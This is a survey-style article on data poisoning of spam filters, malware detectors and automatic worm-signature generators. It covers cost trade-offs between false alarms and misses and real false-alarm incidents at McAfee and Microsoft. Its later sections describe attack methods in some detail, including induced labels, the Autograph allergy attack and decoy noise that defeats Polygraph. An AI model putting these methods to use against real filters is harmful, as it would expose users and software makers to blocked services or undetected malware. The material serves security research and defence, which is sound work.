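# Poisoning malware and spam filters to cause a chosen error: false alarms against harmless items and misses of harmful ones

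## How filters learn, and the two ways they can be wrong

A spam filter separates wanted email from unwanted email, and a malware detector separates ordinary programs from software built to do harm. Many filters of both kinds learn the difference from examples already labelled harmless or harmful. An attacker who can influence those examples can change how the filter classifies later items, and security researchers call this poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Some attackers poison a filter to get a harmful item through, while others want to get a harmless item blocked.

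### From labelled examples to a verdict

Training starts with a collection of items and a label for each. SpamBayes, the free spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied, does it with simple arithmetic. The program breaks every message into words and counts how often each word turns up in spam and in wanted mail. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and wanted messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers of those that contain the word $w$. The raw spam score of the word is then

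$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

In SpamBayes, a word that occurs in 40 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 wanted ones scores 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. The program pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset starting value, because a few occurrences are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one score between 0 (wanted) and 1 (spam). SpamBayes learns which words matter from the counts in its training set, and anyone whose messages enter that set adds to those counts.

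Malware detectors learn in the same way but are more complex. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) turned each file into up to 2,568 numbers describing such things as its size, its headers and the text inside it, then fitted a series of decision trees to 2,626,000 labelled files. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the general method. The learning program picks the rule with the smallest total error from all the rules it can express, usually with a penalty for complexity added. That total includes the error on every training example, regardless of who supplied it.

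All this assumes that future items will resemble past ones, but the resemblance fades as spammers change their wording and malware authors release new families of programs. Joyce and colleagues found that their detector held up well on files from the twelve weeks after its training period, but did worse on 75 malware families that were missing from the training data. Makers therefore retrain their filters. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains its spam filter every week or so on everyone's mail. Antivirus updates are less frequent. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, describe corporate vendors that ship an updated model once a quarter. Retraining keeps the filter current, but each round also gives an attacker another chance to get something into the training set.

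A trained filter gives each item a score and acts on those that score above a chosen threshold. By default, SpamBayes uses two thresholds. It delivers messages that score 0.15 or less as wanted, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". With a single threshold, lowering it catches more malware but blocks more harmless files, and raising it does the reverse, so changing the threshold of a trained filter can't reduce both kinds of error at once.

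### Counting the two errors

Security researchers, like doctors, call a test result "positive" when it indicates something bad. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item that the filter classes as harmful. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that the filter classes as harmless.

The two error rates have different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of *harmless* items that the filter blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of *harmful* items that it passes. Recall, which malware researchers also call the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, so recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, which is what an analyst facing a queue of alarms would want to know.

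Take 1,000,000 files, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that catches 95% of malware.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless files | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Malicious files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

This detector is wrong about only one harmless file in a thousand, yet more than half of its alarms are false. Its precision is 950/1,949, or 48.7%. This happens because harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a thousandth of the harmless files is more than the number of malicious files caught. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about network intrusion detection. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a system's usefulness more than its ability to spot attacks does, and that the rate may have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, this detector would raise about 10 false alarms, and its precision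 would rise to 99%.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list neglect of this effect, the base-rate fallacy, among ten common mistakes in their field. In their example, a detector finds 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They recommend precision and recall for detecting rare events. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for the million files, because the detector in the table is right on 99.895% of them, while one that passed every file would be right on 99.9%.

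Suppose an attacker gets one chosen harmless program blocked and changes nothing else. False alarms rise from 999 to 1,000, the false-positive rate rises from 0.1000% to 0.1001%, and precision falls from 48.74% to 48.72%. If the attacker instead gets one chosen piece of malware through, misses rise from 50 to 51 and recall falls from 95.0% to 94.9%. Either change would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between one week's files and the next, even though the filter would have failed completely for the company that makes the blocked program.

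This is why the usual performance checks catch some poisoning but miss the rest. According to NIST, developers can usually detect poisoning that degrades a whole model by monitoring measures such as precision and recall, but attacks on a few chosen items are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### When the false-positive rate is fixed

Makers of malware detectors usually choose a target false-positive rate first, for instance 0.1%, and then adjust the threshold until the detector meets it, as Raff and colleagues describe. Careful makers do this on validation files, which are labelled files that they keep out of training. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) write in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that malware detection often calls for a rate of 0.01% or less.

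Setting a detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more malware. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, tested a detector that works from a text description of each Windows program. They set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on validation files. On the test files, the false-positive rate was 1.45% and the detector caught 93.47% of the malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught 59.15%, a somewhat generous figure because the threshold was chosen with the test results already known. For the million files above, the looser setting would mean about 14,500 false alarms and 65 misses, and the stricter one 999 false alarms and about 410 misses. Detection does not always fall this sharply. The best models of Nguyen and colleagues still caught 80% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 on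 a large industrial dataset.

Keeping the false alarm rate fixed can also turn an attack that causes false alarms into one that causes misses. If poisoning raises the scores of many harmless files, so that 5,000 of them are above the threshold instead of 999, the maker sees the extra false alarms in the validation data and raises the threshold until the rate is back at 0.1%. All the malware with scores between the old threshold and the new one then gets through.

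How much malware escapes depends on how the poisoning affected the malicious files' scores. If they rose as much as the harmless files' scores, a higher threshold would restore the old performance. Nelson and colleagues tried a similar fix by resetting both SpamBayes thresholds after a broad poisoning attack. The new thresholds kept all wanted mail out of the spam class, but the filter classified almost all the spam as "unsure", even when the attacker had supplied only 1% of the training messages. Whether that counts as a miss depends on the mail program, since some put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Either way, the filter was failing to identify spam. The experiment was preliminary and tested only one filter, so it shows that resetting thresholds can turn false alarms into misses but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

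False alarms also turn into misses only if the maker can see the false alarms rise. When an attacker targets a single harmless program, the validation files look normal, so the maker leaves the threshold where it was and the error remains a false alarm. Even when a maker knows about false alarms, raising the threshold can't always fix them. Raff and colleagues had 58 harmless Office documents, most of them from two widely used financial tools, that a commercial detector kept blocking through several versions, though no attacker was involved. Their scores ran from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to clear them all would have passed almost every file.

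### Changing the item or changing the filter

An attacker who wants spam delivered can rewrite it until a trained filter lets it pass. Researchers call this evasion, and it leaves the filter unchanged. Poisoning changes the filter itself during training, which can make it misjudge items the attacker has never touched.

The difference between disguising an item and changing the filter matters most for false alarms. A malware author can disguise his own program, but he can rarely alter a competitor's program or a stranger's email on its way to the recipient. To make a filter that judges content block them, he generally has to change the filter. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks on learning systems that sought false alarms without touching the training data. They suspect that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to deny people a service.

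In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the filter learns to give a chosen verdict whenever a particular mark is present, then puts that mark on the items he wants misjudged. NIST notes that this requires control over both training items and items the filter judges afterwards.

How much of the training data must an attacker supply? That share is the poisoning ratio. Barreno and colleagues cite a classic worst-case result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li from 1993. If a learner is to keep its error rate at or below $\varepsilon$, an attacker with full control over a share $\beta$ of the examples can in general prevent it once

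$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a guaranteed error of 1%, the attacker needs just under 1% of the data. But the theorem is about error over all items, so it sets no minimum for an attack on one chosen email or program, which can succeed while the overall error hardly changes.

### Where the labels come from

A poisoner needs to influence the training examples, and often their labels too, so it matters who assigns the labels. Email users often do so by marking messages as spam or moving them out of the spam folder. An organisation may also train on all the mail it receives, or only on messages that its filter got wrong. Users and professional analysts also label files when they report that a detector has blocked something harmless and the vendor uses the report to train its next model. Raff and colleagues, who wanted such corrections to take effect immediately on the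 customer's own machine, warned that a single mislabelled file could ruin a model's accuracy. They added a check that estimates the damage before the model accepts further corrections.

Hand labelling is too slow for millions of files, so researchers and companies use the verdicts of antivirus engines as labels. They usually get these from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans submitted files with dozens of engines and shares the results. Joyce and colleagues used about 70 engines there. They labelled a file harmless if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more unrelated engines did. They discarded the files in between.

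That rule includes a waiting period because verdicts change. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first and that at least five flagged later. If these files had been labelled on the first day, they would all have entered the training data as harmless. The rule requires "unrelated" engines because some engines license their technology from one another or share data, so five alarms may reflect a single judgment. Many engines also use machine learning themselves, so a new detector trained on their verdicts can inherit their mistakes.

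Wrong labels of this kind arise without any attacker. Label flipping is the deliberate version, in which someone causes training examples to carry the wrong label. The attacker can do this directly, by altering stored labels or by casting false votes where votes serve as labels. He can also do it indirectly, by presenting an item that misleads a genuine user or antivirus engine into labelling it wrongly. The result is an induced label, which *Trust Under Siege* (2025) calls label spoofing. Passwords and access rules are less effective against induced labels, because the labeller is genuine and nobody has broken into anything.

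NIST calls poisoning "clean-label" when the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Its example is malware that attackers submit to a platform where antivirus signatures supply the label. This description no longer clearly fits when attackers can induce the labels by manipulating antivirus verdicts. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that small changes to a file can reverse these verdicts while the file looks much the same to the detector that learns from them.

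Poisoning can work even with correct labels. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attack messages were spam and were labeled as spam, and the harm came from the words in them.

### Names for the attacks

Most later work on poisoning borrows its vocabulary from the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, which sorts attacks along three axes.

An attack's *influence* is causative if it changes the training data, or exploratory if it only exploits the finished filter. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory.

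*Security violation* refers to the kind of error the attack causes. An "integrity" attack gets harmful items through as false negatives, and their example is a virus author who wants his virus to reach a protected machine. An "availability" attack denies people something they should have, usually through false positives, as when an unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to treat visits to a competitor's web shop as intrusions.

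*Specificity* runs from targeted attacks on a particular item to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of items. Barreno and colleagues treat each of the three axes as a spectrum and let them vary independently, which gives at least eight types of attack.

Later usage lost that independence. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, equates availability attacks with indiscriminate ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) does the same and classifies every targeted or backdoor attack as an integrity attack. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites Barreno and colleagues for the two words but uses them in the newer sense, where "availability" means that overall performance drops and "integrity" means that chosen items go wrong. The names no longer show which error the attacker wants. One of NIST's examples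 of availability poisoning is an attack that makes a detector for industrial control systems miss real attacks, which Barreno and colleagues would call an integrity attack.

The table sets the two usages beside the plainer names used from here on.

| What the attacker wants | Barreno and colleagues | Later usage, as in NIST | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen harmless item blocked | Targeted availability | Integrity | Targeted false-positive attack |
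| Harmless items blocked in general | Indiscriminate availability | Availability | Indiscriminate false-positive attack |
| One chosen harmful item let through | Targeted integrity | Integrity | Targeted false-negative attack |
| Harmful items let through in general | Indiscriminate integrity | Usually availability | Indiscriminate false-negative attack |

The case in the top row can mislead readers of the literature the most. An attack that hides one wanted email is called an availability attack in the older papers and an integrity attack in many newer ones, even though nothing harmful gets through. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* uses a third pair of names, "defamation-oriented" poisoning for attacks that seek false positives and "evasion-oriented" poisoning for those that seek false negatives. "Evasion" there refers to the attacker's aim, and the method is still poisoning.

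## What a false alarm and a miss each cost

Losing a job offer to a spam filter is worse than deleting an unwanted advertisement, although each is one error. Whoever sets a filter's threshold has to decide how much worse. Spam researchers expressed that decision as a formula in 2000, and accidents since then show what it has to take into account.

### Putting a price on each error

Suppose that blocking a wanted message is $\lambda$ times as bad as letting one spam message through. How sure should a filter be before it blocks anything? Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, answered with a rule that takes two lines to derive. Let the cost of passing a spam message be 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the message in question is spam. Blocking it costs $\lambda$ if the message turns out to be wanted, so the expected cost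 of blocking is $\lambda(1-p)$. The expected cost of passing it is $p$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \lambda(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, $\lambda$ is 1 and the filter should block any message whose probability of being spam is above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.9 when $\lambda = 9$ and to 0.999 when $\lambda = 999$.

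The right $\lambda$ depends largely on what happens to a blocked message. A companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000), suggests $\lambda = 1$ for a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox. It suggests 9 for a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address, since resending takes more work than deleting a spam message. For a filter that deletes blocked mail, it accepts 999, the value earlier researchers had used. All three values are unmeasured judgments about what users would find reasonable.

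Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a simple word-counting filter on 481 spam messages that one of them had received and 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list about linguistics. They tested the filter on each tenth of the collection after training it on the other nine tenths. The counts below are calculated from the recall and precision they reported. The first two rows are for their best version and the last is for the plainest.

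| $\lambda$ | Threshold | Wanted messages blocked | Spam passed | Cost with the filter | Cost with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 83 | 85 | 481 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 104 | 122 | 481 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2 | 126 | 2,124 | 481 |

The filter blocked two wanted messages in every row. Those two errors hardly matter at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 999$ they make the filter's weighted error more than four times that of having no filter. A version that reduced each word to its base form blocked no wanted mail at the strictest threshold, but only when it used exactly 300 words and, in a further test, only when it was trained on the whole training set. The researchers concluded that the filter was "not viable" where blocked messages are deleted. Mail about linguistics is easier to tell from spam than most people's mail, so an ordinary inbox would probably have been a harder test.

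The rule also assumes that $p$ is accurate. A strict threshold protects wanted mail that scores below it, but not wanted mail that the filter wrongly scores above it. If poisoned training data push a wanted message's score to 0.9995, even a filter set for $\lambda = 999$ will delete it.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to catch a virus that attacks Windows system files. The update misidentified one of those files, svchost.exe, as the virus. Krebs on Security (2010) described svchost as a common system process that many legitimate programs use. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus program blocked and quarantined the file, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Some users found the file missing altogether. The computers then restarted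 repeatedly, and many lost their network connection.

McAfee refused to say how many machines failed, but put the share at less than half of one percent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that share along with outside guesses of up to 300,000 machines. The two figures are compatible, because McAfee had about 60 million business users and half of one percent of them is 300,000.

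The failures clustered in organisations that ran the same version of Windows everywhere. Reed (2010) reported in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* that about 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the university's health system and medical school went down. The university said that enough machines kept running for patient care to continue, though some departments went back to paper. About a third of hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who had no serious injuries, according to a report from the day archived by Fox News (2015). Police in Kentucky shut down the computers in their patrol cars. In Australia, the technology site Delimiter reported that about 1,100 checkouts failed at the supermarket chain Coles, which had to close several stores.

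McAfee released a corrected update the same day, but many of the broken machines couldn't receive it. Companies had distributed the faulty update with a central management tool, which could not repair computers that had lost their network connection, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. Technicians had to go from desk to desk. The head of one forensics firm expected about 30 minutes of work per computer, which comes to 4,000 hours for Michigan's 8,000. He also knew of a multinational with 50,000 failed PCs, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. Agence France-Presse (2010) reported in *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* that by late on 22 April McAfee estimated most of the affected systems were working again.

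McAfee blamed a recent change to its own testing process, and no attacker was involved. According to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*, the company offered to repay customers' "reasonable expenses" for repairs, apparently without covering lost business, and its chief executive expected the error to cost at least one or two cents a share. Even that repayment offer was unusual. Some antivirus firms had insured customers against malware their products missed, but Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) noted that such schemes rarely covered damage from false alarms.

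### Blocked mail and links at Microsoft, 2025 and 2026

Later accidents at Microsoft broke no computers, but they show that the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the filter does next. Two of them came from machine-learning models in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. From 22 to 24 April 2025, a model classed ordinary Adobe messages as spam. Microsoft said the messages resembled ones that spammers had used, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. On 25 April, a model began to mark mail from Gmail accounts as spam and quarantine it. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reported that Microsoft fixed the problem at the beginning of May.

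Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. On 5 February 2026 an updated rule about web links, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, began to quarantine legitimate messages in Exchange Online. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) lists 12 February as the end of the incident. By then the company had released the last of the messages, so people received their mail up to a week late.

The same kind of mistake did more harm when Outlook.com, Microsoft's free email service, refused some mail from business domains between the evening of 6 November and the morning of 9 November 2026. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, reports that Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules. Independent tests suggested that the affected domains lacked a DMARC record, a public setting that tells other mail services how to check a domain's messages. But senders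 with valid records also had mail refused, according to *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Because Outlook.com refused these messages before delivery, they never reached a junk folder or a quarantine. Microsoft could not restore them, so the only remedy was for the sender to send them again. The sender received an error notice, but Heaton describes it as "full of acronyms" and easy to mistake for a glitch. The intended recipient received nothing. The spam researchers had proposed $\lambda = 9$ for a similar case, but 9 looks too low here because the sender got neither the clear apology they had imagined nor a second address that would accept the message.

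A blocked link does less lasting harm because the user can try it again later. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reported that on 2 September 2026, Microsoft's Safe Links feature treated Google search links in emails and Teams messages as malicious and blocked them for about seven and a half hours. Anyone who needed the page in the meantime could have searched for it directly.

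### What a miss looks like

A false alarm stops somebody from doing something, so people complain. Missed malware looks just like a harmless file that the filter rightly passed, until it does visible damage or a later scan catches it. Joyce and colleagues' collection includes malware that every antivirus engine passed on the first scan, so the verdicts on it were the same as those on ordinary programs.

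Malware that a filter misses can also spread. *Conficker worm hits University of Utah computers* (Associated Press, 2009) reported that the worm infected more than 700 of the university's computers in April 2009. The university first detected it on a Thursday, and by Friday it had reached three hospitals, the medical school and the colleges of nursing, pharmacy and health. A spokesman said patient records were safe but the worm might be collecting login names and passwords from personal computers. Users of those computers therefore bore much of the risk, while the university had to clean up the infection.

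The date of detection does not show how long a worm has been inside a network. The Utah infection is also only a rough example of a filter's miss, because a worm can enter through an unpatched Windows flaw without any filter having judged it harmless. Still, the infection put personal data at risk, which McAfee's error did not. McAfee's error disabled more than eleven times as many computers at Michigan as Conficker infected at Utah. A count of machines would therefore make the false alarm look far worse, but it leaves out any stolen passwords.

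### Who pays, who notices and what can be undone

A missed spam message burdens the person who reads the mail, who can usually just delete it. A false alarm harms both the recipient and the sender, and the sender may have no account with the mail service and no say in how it sets its filter. Missed malware harms the computer's owner and anyone whose data are on it, and a worm also harms strangers. A false alarm about a harmless program harms the program's users and its maker.

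The filter's owner can also choose to protect some senders more than others. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* (Horne, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google opened a programme that gives verified US political committees an easier route past Gmail's spam filter if they keep their spam rate below 0.3%. In terms of the cost rule, Google raised $\lambda$ for these senders and accepted that recipients might see more unwanted mail.

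People notice a false alarm sooner when it affects more of them. McAfee's customers noticed within hours because thousands of computers failed together. Microsoft withdrew its November 2026 update after users complained. A false alarm against one small sender produces few complaints, and perhaps none if the filter deletes the message silently. The person waiting for the message may assume that nobody wrote, so a narrow false alarm can be as hard to notice as a miss.

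Even a visible false alarm can be hard for a small software maker to reverse. In *Official route to request Defender detection review when the affected EXE remains quarantined*, a developer posting as VectorRoute (2026) described two newly built programs that Microsoft's antivirus had quarantined. Microsoft's review form required a copy of the file, but both copies were locked in quarantine. The developer did not claim that the programs were clean, so these may not have been false alarms, but a maker whose program is clean would face the same obstacle.

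Quarantine makes a false alarm easier to reverse because it keeps the item, so Microsoft could deliver the delayed mail of February 2026. But quarantine did little to limit the damage in McAfee's case, because Windows couldn't run without the file and technicians had to restore it by hand. Restoring an item also doesn't recover the time lost while it was missing, such as the hours when a hospital turned patients away. Some effects of a miss are permanent too. An administrator can remove a worm and change every password, but can't retrieve data that the worm has already sent to someone else.

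### What people do after false alarms

False alarms can also cause misses, because people who see too many of them stop taking alarms seriously. Security staff call this alarm fatigue. In the earlier example of a million files, more than half the alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right slightly more often than not. But he would also let through all 950 malicious files that the detector had caught.

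In a case from 2026, attackers hid ValleyRAT, a program that gives outsiders secret access to a computer, in the installer of a Chinese wallpaper application. *Ce logiciel signé cache un malware et les victimes l'ajoutent aux exclusions* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 detections and 1,500 victims in China and India. Some users turned a correct alarm into a miss by adding the application to their antivirus program's list of exclusions so that they could keep using it without alerts. They may have distrusted the antivirus program because of earlier false alarms, or they may just have liked the wallpapers, so the case is weak evidence of alarm fatigue.

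The evidence is firmer that a single false alarm can lead people into new risks. During the Adobe incident of April 2025, Microsoft's security software also flagged links to documents stored in Adobe's cloud. In response, users submitted the documents to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files. BornCity counted more than 1,700 sensitive documents and reported that those from users on the free plan became public. ANY.RUN then made the analyses private. Unlike people with alarm fatigue, these users took the alarm seriously, and they exposed company files by trying to check it.

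McAfee's customers ran a similar risk in 2010, when, according to Agence France-Presse, criminals set up websites that promised a repair but delivered malware. Exempting svchost.exe from future scans to prevent another false alarm would have given malware a place to hide, since malware often injects itself into that process, as Krebs on Security pointed out.

### Are misses always worse?

For spam, the researchers who proposed the cost rule assumed that blocking a legitimate message is worse than letting spam through, and few users would disagree where blocked mail is deleted. People often assume the opposite about security filters, that they should block when in doubt because a missed attack is worse than an inconvenience. That assumption is more plausible for malware, but it still depends on how much harm each error does.

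On the same million files, moving the detector that Basciano and colleagues tested from its looser setting to its stricter one would avoid roughly 13,500 false alarms but add about 345 misses. The stricter setting is therefore better unless a miss does more than about 39 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss might well do that much harm to a company that could lose its customers' data, but it might not to a home user who would only see unwanted advertisements.

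Even a ratio of 39 is an average over all files, and the harm from either error varies enormously from one file to the next. Wrongly blocking a wallpaper application is a nuisance, while wrongly blocking svchost.exe closed shops and delayed operations. Because of this variation, neither error is always worse than the other. The variation also makes accidents an uncertain guide to attacks. An accident affects whatever file happens to confuse the filter, but an attacker can choose a harmless program whose loss would do the most damage, or the piece of malware he most needs to get through.

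## Worm detectors, 2006: blocking good traffic or missing the worm

In 2006, three groups of researchers showed how an attacker could choose which kind of error a system made when it automatically generated rules for blocking computer worms. One group made such a system block legitimate web requests. Another prevented a system from finding a useful rule against a worm. The third group, which had designed one of the systems, studied both kinds of error.

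### How Autograph and Polygraph wrote their rules

Security experts used to write blocking rules, called signatures, by hand. According to *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005), the experts typically finished hours or days after a new worm appeared. That was too slow for a worm like SQL Slammer, which infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Autograph, a system from 2004, monitored the traffic entering an organisation's network. It first looked for scanners, machines that try many addresses in search of a victim, and counted an address as a scanner after too many failed connections. Anything that address then sent over successful connections went into a "suspicious pool". Once the pool was large enough, Autograph cut its contents into blocks and turned the most widespread blocks into rules. The network's gateway then dropped any incoming traffic that contained one of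 those blocks.

A single block of bytes is little use for detecting a polymorphic worm, which re-encodes itself for each new victim. But the worm must still send certain fixed pieces to exploit a flaw in the victim's software. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all of them required such pieces. Some pieces were only two or three bytes long and also appeared in ordinary traffic, so Polygraph combined several in one rule.

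Polygraph compared the suspicious pool with a pool of normal traffic and could write three types of rule. A conjunction rule blocks traffic that contains every piece on a list, and a subsequence rule also requires the pieces to come in a set order. A Bayes rule works more like a spam filter. It gives each piece $t$ a score,

$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{suspicious})}{P(t \mid \text{normal})}$$

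and blocks traffic in which the scores add up to more than a threshold.

A crude first detector labelled the traffic automatically, such as Autograph's count of failed connections or a honeypot, a decoy computer with no legitimate visitors. An attacker could easily mislead either one. If his machine behaved like a scanner, Autograph treated everything it sent afterwards as worm traffic, a label the attacker had induced. Because the rules described what the pool of labelled worm traffic had in common, an attacker who supplied enough of that pool could decide what the rules would match.

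### Rules against legitimate requests

In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) used this control for a targeted false-positive attack, to get harmless requests for a chosen web page blocked. They called it an allergy attack, and as in an allergy, the defence itself causes the harm.

They tested the attack on a public prototype of Autograph, using recorded traffic. The targets were three pages on their own department's website at the University of Texas. They got Autograph to class two machines they controlled as scanners, then had those machines send material from an ordinary request for a target page. To make the test harder, they assumed that administrators had already barred Autograph from writing rules based on requests for the target pages or five related pages. At every workable combination of settings, at least eight of ten rounds produced a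 rule that blocked the target.

The attack was often less precise than intended. Many of the rules matched every web request from Internet Explorer, the browser used in the test, so an attack on one page would have shut many visitors out of the whole site. The recordings also left out the constant scanning by strangers on the internet, which would have diluted the pool. Chung and Mok expected that more machines would overcome the dilution, but they didn't test this.

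Chung and Mok blamed the way Autograph chose its rules. It looked for recurring content without checking whether that content played any part in an attack. It also identified suspicious senders by their failed connections but wrote rules about the content of their messages, so an attacker could put anything in those messages. Chung and Mok examined the published designs of eight other systems and found the same weakness in most of them. The exception was Vigilante, which replayed an attack in isolation, recorded how it took control of the program and wrote a rule to match inputs that would have the same effect. An ordinary web request would not have that effect, so it would not match.

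### Decoys that hide the worm

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), tested an attack meant to make Polygraph miss worms. Each copy of the worm arrives with one or two decoys, harmless connections that resemble the worm but lack the fixed pieces it needs. The first detector can't distinguish the decoys from the worm, so it puts both in the suspicious pool.

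Polygraph was designed to handle some innocent traffic in the pool. For conjunction and subsequence rules, it first grouped similar connections, starting with pairs whose shared content was rarest in normal traffic. The grouping was greedy: it took the best pair at each step and never reversed a choice. Each decoy shared random filler with its own copy of the worm, and this filler was rarer in normal traffic than the fixed pieces common to all the copies. Polygraph therefore tended to pair each copy with its decoy and produce rules based on filler that the next copy would not contain.

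The Bayes rules had a different weakness, which was that they scored every piece as separate evidence, even when several pieces were overlapping parts of one phrase. The decoys contained fragments of phrases found in a modest share of normal web requests. A normal request containing the whole phrase received the score for every fragment and could score higher than the worm.

Polygraph was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. They tested it on a simulated worm and on web requests recorded at a university. With ten copies of the worm and one decoy for each, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of 100,459 normal requests. At the next higher threshold they tried, the rule missed every copy.

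They then measured how often the attack left Polygraph without a useful rule. A conjunction or subsequence rule counted as useless if it didn't match the worm, and a Bayes rule if it could catch the worm only by blocking more than 1% of normal requests. They ran the test 45 times with one pair of phrases in the decoys and 20 times with another.

| Rules made useless | First pair, one decoy | First pair, two decoys | Second pair, one decoy | Second pair, two decoys |
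|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a pool in which 80% of the traffic was noise. Perdisci and colleagues concluded that deliberate noise could defeat it at 50%, or one decoy for each copy of the worm. That is true of the Bayes rules, but at 50% noise all three types of rule failed together in fewer than half the runs, so a network that used all three would more often than not have kept at least one useful rule. With two decoys per copy, the noise was about 67%, still below the claimed 80% limit, and the attack succeeded in most runs.

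### Correct labels, misleading samples

A better first detector would have stopped the decoys, because they don't break into anything. But Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that correct labels were not enough to protect their own system, even assuming that the suspicious pool held only genuine copies of the worm.

Their attacks on conjunction rules were false-negative attacks. The copies carry extra pieces that do nothing, and Polygraph puts into its rule every piece that all the copies so far have in common. A later copy that lacks one of the useless pieces then gets through. Suppose there are $\alpha$ extra pieces and each copy carries any given one with probability $p$. After $s$ copies, about $\alpha p^s$ of the extra pieces have appeared in every copy and become part of the rule. A new copy is blocked only if it has all of them, so the expected share of copies that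 the rule misses is

$$F = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

If the worm has 400 extra pieces, each appearing in a given copy with probability 0.995, a rule learned from 100 copies contains about 242 useless pieces and misses 70% of new copies. A rule learned from 500 copies would still miss about 15%. Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real web server exploit, using random bytes in place of the worm's code, and the measured results agreed with the formula.

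In a second version of the attack, every copy of the worm starts with all the extra pieces, and the worm drops one each time a new rule comes out. Each rule is therefore out of date on arrival until Polygraph has received 400 copies.

To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that could infect a million machines while Polygraph watched 1,000 addresses. Between samples, the worm infected about a thousandth of the vulnerable machines that were still clean. If Polygraph needed five samples to find a good rule, the worm infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%, before it was stopped. If Polygraph needed 400, the worm infected 330,000, or 33%. The version with random pieces infected 305,000. The model assumed that new rules reached every network instantly and that the worm chose its targets at random. Both assumptions favour the defender, so a real outbreak might have gone further.

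Neither version worked against the Bayes rules. Polygraph set the threshold for these rules using normal traffic, so extra pieces only raised the worm's score and made it easier to catch.

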